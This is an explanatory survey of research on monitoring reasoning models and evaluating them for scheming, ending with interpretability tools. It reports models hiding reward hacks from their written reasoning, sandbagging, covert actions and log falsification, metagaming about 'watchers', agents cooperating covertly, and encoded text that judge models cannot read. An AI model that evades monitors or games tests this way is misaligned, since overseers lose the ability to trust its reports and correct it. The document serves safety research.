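If reasoning does drift, supervising it is a risky remedy, because it can produce reasoning that reads well but leaves out what a monitor is looking for. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a result from the safety card of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run in which the model's reasoning directly affected its training. The model sometimes hacked the reward, earning it without doing the task as intended. The share of these hacks that its reasoning left out rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the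 training process, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

### Whether a weaker model can follow the steps

Even clear English can skip steps the reader needs. This matters for monitoring because the judge model is often weaker than the model it watches. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested whether weak models could use stronger models' reasoning.

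They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school logic puzzles. They then gave a weak model the first part of a successful piece of reasoning and asked it to finish the problem. Let μ(x) be the average accuracy of the weak models after they have seen the first x% of the steps. The main score, which the study calls first-order transfer utility, is the average over all the cut-off points X:

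FOTU = (1/|X|) Σ_{x ∈ X} μ(x).

A high score means that the reasoning helps the weak models throughout, and not only when it finally states the answer. These are the results for six of the twelve models:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for helping weak models (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning 32B | 58% | 2 |
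| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 7 |

Greater ability doesn't have to make a model's reasoning harder for a weak model to use. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing models rank lowest. That is true of GPT-OSS-120B, but Kimi and DeepSeek-R1 are also among the four most accurate models, and they rank first and third. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, but across the twelve overall rankings the correlation is only about −0.17.

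Long reasoning often helped the weak models more than short reasoning. OpenReasoning wrote 5,716 tokens on average and Gemma 3 12B wrote 686. Length did not fully explain the ranking, which stayed similar after the researchers adjusted for it. The ranking also stayed similar when they used only the part of the reasoning before the correct answer first appeared, so the weak models were not just copying the answer.

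Finishing a calculation is a different task from noticing misbehaviour, but the researchers found that transfer utility helped predict how well weak monitors could check reasoning in mathematics and logic. It was a weaker predictor when the reasoning depended on facts, perhaps because a weak monitor can't check a fact it doesn't know, however clearly the text states it.

The study left out the leading commercial models because their providers release only summaries of the reasoning. Sometimes outsiders don't get even the summaries. The AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of Astra's were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

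### Reasoning that does not decide the answer

A weak model may be able to follow every step of an explanation that had no effect on the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, which depend only on the final answer, prevents such explanations.

They cut off a model's reasoning after each token and made it answer at once. Let p_k be the probability of the model's answer after the first k of T reasoning tokens. Causal importance is then

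CIR = (1/T) Σ_{k=1..T} JS( p_k , p_T ),

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far two probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. If the model has settled on its answer before it writes anything, p_k hardly changes and the score is close to zero.

A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether someone else could get the answer from the reasoning. The researchers removed any statement of the answer and gave the rest to a stronger model, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning counted as sufficient if the stronger model gave the same answer both times. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass without including every step.

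The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on each of 40 types of puzzle. Causal importance fell for 19 types and sufficiency fell for 17. For 18 types, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model had effectively chosen its answer before it wrote its reasoning. After training on geometry problems, the model wrote out equations and used them, but on puzzles about rearranging a matrix, its accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

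Yu and colleagues think the model didn't need reasoning for many of these puzzles. When they trained it to answer directly, it did about as well or better on the puzzles where its reasoning had scored low on both measures. Both measures rose reliably only where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to what a model is doing on tasks that are hard for it.

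The study used small models without earlier training in long reasoning, so its counts don't apply to the leading models. It also found two remedies. One was to have the model imitate a few good examples before reinforcement learning. The other was to reward causal importance and sufficiency along with the right answer, which didn't reduce accuracy. The second remedy trains the reasoning directly, as Google's small run did, and developers would need to check that it doesn't make models leave out their reward hacks too.

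### What models leave out

Experiments with hints measure omissions more directly. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. If the hint changed a model's answer, faithful written reasoning should have included the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning included it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

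Neither model is current, but OpenAI still uses this test design. In one of its tests, on health questions with patients' opinions, the planted information shifted Astra's answers. Astra's reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of the planted information, so a monitor had trouble detecting the influence even when the reasoning was long. Astra's final answers mentioned the information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed some of the evidence.

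A model doesn't need to reason to follow a hint, so the hints in these experiments are especially easy to omit from its written reasoning. A plan with many steps should be harder to omit if the model can only work it out in writing.

A model's reasoning sometimes shows what it is doing more accurately than its output does. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* summarises a test in which Claude Mythos Preview had to continue transcripts that already contained small attempts to compromise research. When it carried on with the attempt, it was much more likely than earlier Claude models to produce output that didn't match its reasoning. A monitor could catch such a mismatch by comparing the two.

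### Longer problems without written steps

A monitor has no reasoning to check when a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning. Greenblatt asked models questions about atomic numbers and found that they could chain two or three facts this way. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured such abilities on a common scale, the time horizon, which is the time a typical person needs for questions that the model gets right half the time without a chain of thought.

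The researchers used recorded human times when available, and otherwise small trials or estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. They also measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens o3-mini needed to solve each question in eight attempts. Models like GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

Astra then far exceeded that trend. The AI Security Institute estimated its horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. At one doubling a year, an increase of that size would take about three years. The Institute warns that the estimate may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data. But OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks without reasoning, including ones where it had to give a number immediately, with no room to work the problem out in the answer.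 Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can also solve more without written reasoning.

The model's design may contribute. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a press report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the written sequence. That reasoning leaves no text, even if the model is honest, so a monitor would need to read the model's activations instead.

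### Whether models can control their reasoning text

For much of 2026, the most reassuring evidence was that models were bad at controlling their chains of thought. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a test with over 13,000 tasks. Each task combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a certain word. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

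The 13 models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%, and telling them that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. When GPT-5.2 had to avoid the word "XOR" in its reasoning, it used the word, noted the mistake, and then used it four more times while discussing what to do. A model that fails at this would probably also fail to keep a plan out of its reasoning.

Larger models were somewhat better at controlling their written reasoning, but longer reasoning made control harder. Reinforcement learning also seemed to weaken control. One model's control score fell more than tenfold during training in mathematics. OpenAI cautioned that nobody knew why control was so low or whether it would stay low. It also cautioned that following an instruction about style is only a proxy for hiding a bad intention.

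It did not stay low. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on control and on mathematics without reasoning.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions about reasoning followed, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions about reasoning followed (AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon in mathematics without written reasoning (AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

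GPT-5.5 had followed only 1.7% of the instructions in OpenAI's test at the same length. Astra could write a whole calculation in alternating capital and small letters. When OpenAI asked it a trivia question and told it to think about anything else, it described a mug on a sunlit desk and then answered correctly. Astra could fill its reasoning with an unrelated description because it didn't need that space to work out the answer, so the example also shows why control over written reasoning is hard to distinguish from the ability to reason without writing.

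Astra may not have been the first model with this ability. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, had even stronger control, and that nobody had noticed because CoT-Control didn't exist when Gemini was released. OpenAI's reassuring result therefore held for the models in its study but not for every model of the time. Gemini's control was what this reference calls an unsearched ability.

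Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, unlike that of OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI is still investigating why, but is quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible. Control still weakens as reasoning gets longer, so that part of the March result holds.

### How much less a monitor can catch

Control and the ability to reason without writing could both help a model avoid detection. OpenAI also tested detection itself, using a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a monitor to answer questions about what the tested model had done. The questions covered whether a planted hint had changed the answer, which steps the model had taken to solve a problem, and whether it had tried to hack its reward.

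The score combines the share of true cases that the monitor catches (the true positive rate) with the share of other cases that it correctly clears (the true negative rate):

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. When it saw only actions and outputs, it did better on Astra. Part of that gain is not reassuring, because in one test Astra was just worse at hiding what it had done. When the monitor saw everything, it again did worse on Astra at most lengths, so the extra evidence in Astra's actions did not make up for what was missing from its reasoning.

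Most of the loss came from shorter reasoning. Astra more often wrote very little or nothing, and what it did write often left out evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, the gap largely closed on three of the tests but remained on two others, including the one with patients' opinions.

On impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe its workaround openly as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described its workaround as normal code modularisation. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, and people also describe their own shortcuts in favourable terms. But a monitor that looks for admissions is more likely to miss workarounds described the way Astra described them.

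OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that the decline was "based on tests that explicitly asked it to evade monitoring", but its system card also reports a decline in tests without any such request. Those tests matter more for everyday monitoring, because a model can become harder to monitor simply by writing less.

When OpenAI did ask Astra to evade monitoring, the model sometimes succeeded, but it could not hide reasoning that it needed. OpenAI gave it extra mathematics problems that it could solve only with a chain of thought and told it to keep the work secret. A monitor with access to everything detected the mathematics every time. For now, the risk is greatest for misbehaviour that takes little reasoning, and the range of such misbehaviour grows as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning.

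OpenAI expects the trend to continue. In November, its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase control. Reasoning without a chain of thought improved with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model. The researchers acknowledge that these are indirect measures of monitorability. But lower perplexity means better prediction of text, which is the aim of pre-training, so developers may make models harder to monitor without doing anything unusual.

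## How hidden abilities weaken evaluations for scheming

Before releasing a model, developers run scheming evaluations, which put it in situations where it could gain by deceiving the people it works for. Evaluators might tell the model that a high score will stop the company from releasing it, then check whether it gives wrong answers on purpose. Developers use the results to argue that a model couldn't scheme successfully, or that it doesn't try to. Either argument can fail if evaluators overlook something the model can do or has worked out.

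### What each argument assumes

Anthropic (2025) used both arguments in a pilot risk report, citing weak deception abilities on complex tasks and a lack of consistent dangerous goals. For each claim, it considered whether deception could have distorted the evidence. The table lists the assumptions behind such arguments.

| Argument | Premise | Does it depend on observers noticing what matters? |
|---|---|---|
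| Cannot scheme | Serious harm from scheming requires certain abilities | Yes. Someone has to think of the ways to cause harm without them |
| Cannot scheme | A model with those abilities would pass the tests | Yes. The tests cover only forms of the ability that someone thought of |
| Cannot scheme | The model did its best | Yes. Evaluators have to detect sandbagging |
| Cannot scheme | The model failed the tests | Mostly no. The scores show this |
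| Does not try | The tests gave the model a reason and a chance to scheme | Partly. Evaluators have to guess what would tempt it |
| Does not try | The model acts the same way outside tests | Yes. Evaluators have to know whether it recognised the test |
| Does not try | Graders recognise scheming when it happens | Yes. They have to find the evidence and understand it |
| Does not try | Graders found little or no scheming | No. The records show this |

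An ability that evaluators did not look for mainly weakens the argument that a model cannot scheme. Unreadable text and unverbalised reasoning do more to weaken the argument that it does not try to, because they can keep graders from seeing a plan or learning that the model recognised the test.

### Testing whether a model could scheme

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a detailed argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, could not cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out its structure. Let H be severe harm through scheming, S the stealth of a highly skilled human, and A basic situational awareness. Then

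H → (S and A),
not S, or not A,
therefore not H.

Phuong and colleagues wrote five tests for stealth, a model's ability to get around oversight, and eleven for situational awareness, its ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one test of each kind. In the stealth test, the model works in customer support and has to resolve as many tickets as possible while following rules that slow it down. A separate system checks occasionally and penalises violations, so the model scores highest if it identifies when it can break the rules undetected. In the situational-awareness test, the task requires the model to write more at a time than a setting allows. The model can succeed only if it detects the limit and edits its own configuration.

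Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational-awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges Google counted (the original paper had five), about the same as the Gemini 2.5 models. It made notable gains on two situational-awareness challenges but did much worse on one stealth challenge. Google gave the model 50 attempts but set no explicit rule for what score would make the risk unacceptable, because it considered the method too new.

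The result still mattered to Google's conclusion. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro showed a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, which cast doubt on the argument that the model didn't try to scheme. Google nevertheless judged severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness to succeed.

Google has since made these abilities a regular part of its risk assessments. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a level of stealth and situational awareness at which Google could no longer rule out a model significantly undermining human control. When a model reaches that level, Google periodically assesses the risk and adds safeguards if needed, such as monitoring the chain of thought. If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, Google accepts the risk "because it should not possess the capabilities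 required".

So it matters how Google decides whether a model has reached the level, but the definition includes no tests or scores. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* argues that Google could define the level more precisely.

### Abilities that the tests leave out

Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing the 2025 argument. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show stealth or situational awareness on Google's own tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. The situational-awareness tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, and the stealth tests overlapped more than their number suggested. It was also unclear whether the argument covered only the model or also the tools and long-term memory it might have in use.

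A list of tests can omit an ability such as control over written reasoning, which went unnoticed in Gemini 3.1 Pro. This control would help a model hide a plan from a monitor that reads its reasoning, so a low score on older stealth tests could have been misleading. Writing in a code that the monitor can't read would also help a model hide a plan.

The argument needs the model to lack only one of the two abilities, stealth or situational awareness, so it still holds if a model is stealthier than the tests detected but doesn't understand its situation. The argument is weaker if a single cause can hide both abilities. A sandbagging model could fail both sets of tests on purpose, and Barrett and colleagues point out that Google offered no proof that Gemini had not done so. Sandbagging this way requires some situational awareness, but low situational-awareness scores can't by themselves rule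 out sandbagging, because the model could have failed those tests deliberately.

Audits for sandbagging are unreliable, which matters for current models. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Underperformance can have innocent causes, but it makes low scores harder to interpret.

The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires so much stealth. They cited two accidents at companies with ordinary human oversight. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. If a bad change can get past review by accident, a model with access to the same systems might get one past on purpose without exceptional skill.

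Even a sound result wouldn't last long. The argument relies on models lacking certain abilities, and Barrett and colleagues note that developers are working to create some of them, because models are more useful when they understand their surroundings and use their tools well.

### Less covert behaviour, more awareness of tests

If developers can't show that a model is unable to scheme, they need evidence that it doesn't try. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports the best-known attempt to produce such evidence, a joint study with Apollo Research. The study measured covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information.

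The researchers trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a set of rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception. A model that can't comply should refuse the task and tell a person. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, with more than 180 scenarios in total. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

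The trained models also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which could have reduced covert actions without making the models more honest. To check whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers edited the models' chains of thought. Removing reasoning about being tested made covert actions more common, and adding it made them less common.

A rough calculation limits how much of the fall in o3 this can explain. Suppose that training changed nothing except how often o3 recognised a test, and that o3 never acted covertly when it did. Let a be the share of tests that it recognised after training. In tests that it didn't recognise, it would still have acted covertly at least 13% of the time, so

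(1 − a) × 13% ≤ 0.4%, which gives a ≥ 97%.

So o3 would have had to recognise nearly every test for awareness to explain the whole fall. That is unlikely but possible, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

The improvement was smaller in conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI doesn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller, but one possibility is that the models were less likely to think they were being tested.

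Models don't always behave better when they realise they are being tested. A model may recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it rewards obedience, and so follow a harmful instruction. Gemini has sometimes behaved worse after reasoning that a scenario was artificial, apparently because it treated the scenario as a puzzle that needed unconventional solutions. A test score can therefore overstate or understate how often a model misbehaves outside the test.

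### Reasoning about watchers and scoreboards

In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which traced where this kind of reasoning comes from. The term comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge that the character wouldn't have. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. For example, a model that has to fix some software might consider whether hidden tests will catch its shortcut.

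Metagaming includes evaluation awareness but is broader. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and even if it is wrong about how the oversight works. In some scenarios the model's reasoning was so elaborate that the researchers couldn't tell whether it believed it was in a test.

The study followed a part of o3's training that used reinforcement learning to improve its abilities, before any safety or alignment training. Over this period, the rate at which o3 wrote during alignment tests that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training included no such tests. The rate stayed at zero on tests of ability, so o3 was not just calling every test an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test, and OpenAI has seen similar increases in more recent training.

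Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change. In a test called Log Falsification, metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

Incentives affected how much o3 reasoned about being evaluated. In another test, Sandbagging QA, the researchers told o3 that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. As training went on, it reasoned more and more about being in an evaluation. This increase did not occur when they said that scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment. Both versions were tests, but only the first gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose, so an evaluator who used only the second would have missed the change.

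The words o3 used were also hard to follow. As training continued, it wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and more of these uses referred to something outside the story that was monitoring or grading the model. The researchers needed extensive manual review to find such terms, whereas o3's better-known strange words are easy to spot. Across the five tests the researchers examined most closely, o3 also wrote "Redwood", the name of a safety research organisation, more often than "OpenAI". Although every word was ordinary English, a search for words such as "test" or "evaluation" would have missed some of this reasoning.

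Metagaming is not itself misbehaviour. The researchers found no sign that o3 had adopted a malicious persona, and its rate of misaligned actions in the survey test they examined ended close to where it started. But a model that behaves well because it expects oversight may behave differently when it expects none, and it may misjudge whether it is being overseen.

Metagaming also occurs in real use. OpenAI manually confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, its programming assistant, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The model showed no awareness of being in real use in any of the confirmed cases. These rates cover only metagaming that the model wrote down and the monitor flagged.

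### Two explanations for cleaner reasoning

The study then compared o3 late in this training with the version OpenAI released after alignment training. In Log Falsification, the model is strongly instructed to pursue a goal and must record values that exceed a required limit, which pressures it to falsify the log.

| Test | Measure | Before alignment training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | Metagaming | 54.9% | 2.7% |
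| Log Falsification | Misaligned actions | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Sandbagging QA | Metagaming | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Sandbagging QA | Misaligned actions | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The Sandbagging QA results are worrying because the reasoning and the misbehaviour both increased, but they are easy to interpret because both are visible. On a third test, an impossible coding task, alignment training only slightly reduced metagaming, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

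The apparent success on Log Falsification is hard to interpret. Alignment training may have taught o3 to keep honest records for good reasons, in which case it had less need to think about graders. Or o3 may still have concluded, without writing it down, that someone was probably checking, and kept honest records for that reason. OpenAI considers both explanations possible and is working on ways to tell them apart.

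Bayes' rule shows why the figures can't settle this on their own. Let F be the observed fall in both metagaming and misaligned actions. Then

P(honest | F) / P(concealing | F) = [P(honest) / P(concealing)] × [P(F | honest) / P(F | concealing)].

If both explanations would lead to about the same fall, the last factor is close to 1 and the observation barely changes the odds, so an evaluator who suspected concealment before the training should suspect it about as much afterwards. Useful evidence would have to be more likely under one explanation than the other. For example, evaluators could compare the model's behaviour when it has good reason to believe nobody can check its work with its behaviour otherwise, or look for evaluation awareness in its activations.

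The second explanation has a precedent. In the small Google training run described earlier, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% in relative terms while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%, according to the safety report that Cheng quotes. Someone who counted only the words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. But Google's run put direct pressure on the reasoning text. If OpenAI's alignment training did not, the same is less likely to have happened to o3.

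### Who can judge text that only one model understands

In all of these tests, somebody has to read what the model wrote, and usually that reader is a judge model. Erziev argues that encoded text undermines this arrangement, and suggests that evaluations for scheming need careful checking as a result. The argument runs as follows:

1. Models can understand, and possibly write, text in more encodings than a fixed program can check.
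2. Evaluators therefore need a language model as the judge.
3. Another model may be unable to read the text, so the model has to judge itself.
4. Models tend to favour their own output, so this judgement is biased.
5. If the judge is instead a weaker version of the same model, the stronger one might learn to switch to a language that the judge doesn't understand.

Tests of whether models can read encoded text support the concern about other models. Of the 301 encodings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood without a hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku could not read 236, Qwen2.5 32B could not read 280, and GPT-4o mini could not read 300. Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o mini, which come from other companies, would have been nearly useless as judges if they had to read the text unaided.

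There is less evidence that models can write in these encodings. Erziev's count covers only reading, although some models did reply in encoded text. To hide a plan, a model would have to write it accurately in an encoding and then use it. Several models had difficulty reasoning in ROT13, which suggests that this is much harder than understanding a short instruction.

Judges other than the model itself may also be able to assess the text. All the encodings in the study have a fixed rule, so a judge with time and the ability to run programs could look for it. Evaluators could also give the text to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the conversation, and ask for a translation. They could then encode the translation again and compare the result with the original. This check works for a code with a fixed rule, but not for compressed text like BabelTele.

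When a model has to judge itself, scheming may be a bigger problem than a preference for its own writing. Evaluators could measure that preference by adding known examples of misbehaviour and counting how many the model excuses. But a scheming model has a reason to protect its plan, so it might report the planted examples honestly and lie about the real ones. Evaluators would then be relying on the honesty they set out to test. Using a fresh copy as the judge may not help, because it has the same parameters and may have the same goals.

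Whether a stronger model would learn to switch languages depends on what its training rewards. Training could favour text that the overseer can't read if the overseer approves it, but discourages such text if the overseer rejects it. Erziev also points out that the problem would shrink if models became more alike in what they can read.

This suggests a simple defence, which is to treat unreadable text as a warning sign. Flagging is more practical in an evaluation than in a public product, where it would catch a lot of legitimate text. An evaluation has far fewer transcripts and no customers waiting, so evaluators can investigate every flagged passage or count it as a failure.

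Byzantine musical symbols are therefore a poor way to hide a scheme from an attentive evaluator. A scheme is harder to detect in text that looks normal. The word "watchers" wouldn't trigger a check for strange characters, and a judge model could rate the sentence containing it as clear while misidentifying who the watchers are.

Legibility scores have the same weakness. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google reported that 99.98% of transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's output. These figures are good evidence that the model rarely wrote obvious gibberish, but weaker evidence that readers understood every word as the model used it.

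### Tests for hazardous knowledge

Similar problems affect tests of whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro with multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and experts tried to get useful help from it. Its answers were accurate but generally not new or detailed enough to significantly help an attacker with low or medium resources. Google concluded that the model was below the dangerous level.

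The conclusion assumes that the model did its best and that the experts asked the right questions. Developers no longer take the first assumption for granted. In its chapter on these weapons, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. The second assumption is harder to check, because an expert may not think to ask for a kind of help that no human assistant could give, and a model's knowledge may be spread across subjects that no single expert covers.

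Unreadable text is less of a concern here than in tests for scheming, because a person has to understand the model's help to use it. It matters mainly for the filters developers place around a model, which can miss an exchange written in a code that both the user and the model can use.

Evaluators can also measure what people achieve with a model's help, so they don't have to recognise a dangerous answer. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google considered early results from a randomised laboratory trial in which some novices had access to language models and others had only the internet. The trial used an older Gemini model, so it couldn't reveal abilities that were new in Gemini 3 Pro. Novices may also miss an ability that a more skilled user would find.

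### Whether the remaining checks are enough

No public report appears to show a model using text that people can't read to carry out a scheme on its own initiative. The models in Erziev's study wrote in code because someone had prompted them to, and o3's strange words were probably not a way to hide schemes. The lack of reports is some evidence that models don't scheme in exotic encodings, because those are easy to notice. It is much weaker evidence that they don't scheme using ordinary words with private meanings, which took OpenAI's researchers a lot of manual work to find.

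*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that AI agents inside OpenAI cooperated covertly before a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Agents can cooperate covertly without a secret code, because even plain messages can go unnoticed if nobody reads the place where the agents leave them. A monitor that understands every language therefore still has to look at the right text.

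Developers can also reply that they don't depend on any single check. A schemer would have to avoid giving itself away in ability tests, in staged temptations, in its written reasoning and in its actions after release. If check i misses a scheme with probability m_i, and the checks fail independently, the probability that all of them miss it is

m_1 × m_2 × … × m_n.

Three checks that each miss 20% of schemes would together miss only 0.8% if their misses were independent, but still 20% if they all missed the same schemes.

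Evaluation awareness could make checks fail together. A model could hold back its abilities, pass up chances to misbehave and leave its plan out of its reasoning, all because it recognises a test. More staged tests would then help little. Monitoring real work is less likely to fail for the same reason, because the model's guess about whether it is in a test matters less when every action has real consequences. But the model may still behave better when it expects to be monitored.

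Researchers could measure how much the checks overlap by running all of them on the same set of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden trait, and counting the models that every check misses. The result would depend on how closely these models resembled one that had learned to scheme without anyone intending it. It would still be a better estimate than multiplying the checks' separate miss rates, because multiplying assumes that the checks fail independently, which nobody has demonstrated.

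## Turning a model's internal states into readable text

If a model recognises a test but doesn't write that it has, its activations might still reveal the recognition, because the model has to represent it in some form to act on it. But activations are lists of numbers, and evaluators rarely know in advance what to look for in them. They need a tool that can recover what a model represents but doesn't write, without being told what to look for.

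In May 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues), which describes a method for training language models to put activations into English. Older tools do parts of the same job.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles

A linear probe tests an activation for one chosen property. To build a probe for evaluation awareness, researchers can collect activations from prompts that mention an evaluator and from prompts that mention a real user, then subtract one group's average from the other's. This gives a direction w, and the probe's score for a new activation h is

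w · h = Σ_i w_i h_i.

A high score means that h resembles the activations from the evaluator prompts. Probes take little compute, and because the score is just a sum of products, it can't contain an invented explanation. But someone has to choose which property to probe for, and the score may reflect anything else that differs between the two groups of prompts. In the sandbagging audit described earlier, probes for deception reacted to harmless double negatives.

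Nobody has to choose a property for a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a restricted code. In the sparse kind, the code has a great many entries, but training penalises the network for using more than a few at once. It therefore learns to write each activation as

h ≈ Σ_i c_i d_i,

where the d_i are directions in a learned dictionary and nearly all the c_i are zero. Many directions match a recognisable concept, such as a place or a grammatical pattern. The dictionary comes without names, though, so a person or a model has to look at the texts that activate a direction most and work out what they have in common. As Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out, this method also can't express a concept that the dictionary doesn't cover.

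An activation oracle is a language model, often a copy of the one under study, that researchers train to accept activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in plain language. They can ask it, for example, whether the model thinks it is being tested. The training needs examples with known answers, and the oracle can use the question itself to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked their oracle why a model had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, and the oracle invented a reason about memorable brand names. Oracles can also miss concepts present in an activation, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). They don't give any measure of confidence either. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that the best substitute for free-text answers is to sample twenty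 and count how many agree.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with English sentences. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the target model, which is the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Training repeats four steps:

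1. The target model processes ordinary text, and the researchers record an activation h from one layer.
2. The verbaliser receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description z, usually four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor reads z, without access to h, and produces its estimate AR(z).
4. An update to each model makes the difference between h and AR(z) smaller.

The researchers scale every activation to the same length. The quantity they minimise, the reconstruction loss, is the average squared distance

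L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activation from the description. The verbaliser can't be trained this way because nobody has correct descriptions to train it on, so it learns by reinforcement learning. Its reward is −‖h − AR(z)‖², the negative squared error between the original activation h and the activation reconstructed from the description z.

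An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train both models on example summaries. They cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. During later reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to this initial style.

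The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E ‖h − AR(z)‖² / E ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what one would get by guessing the average every time.

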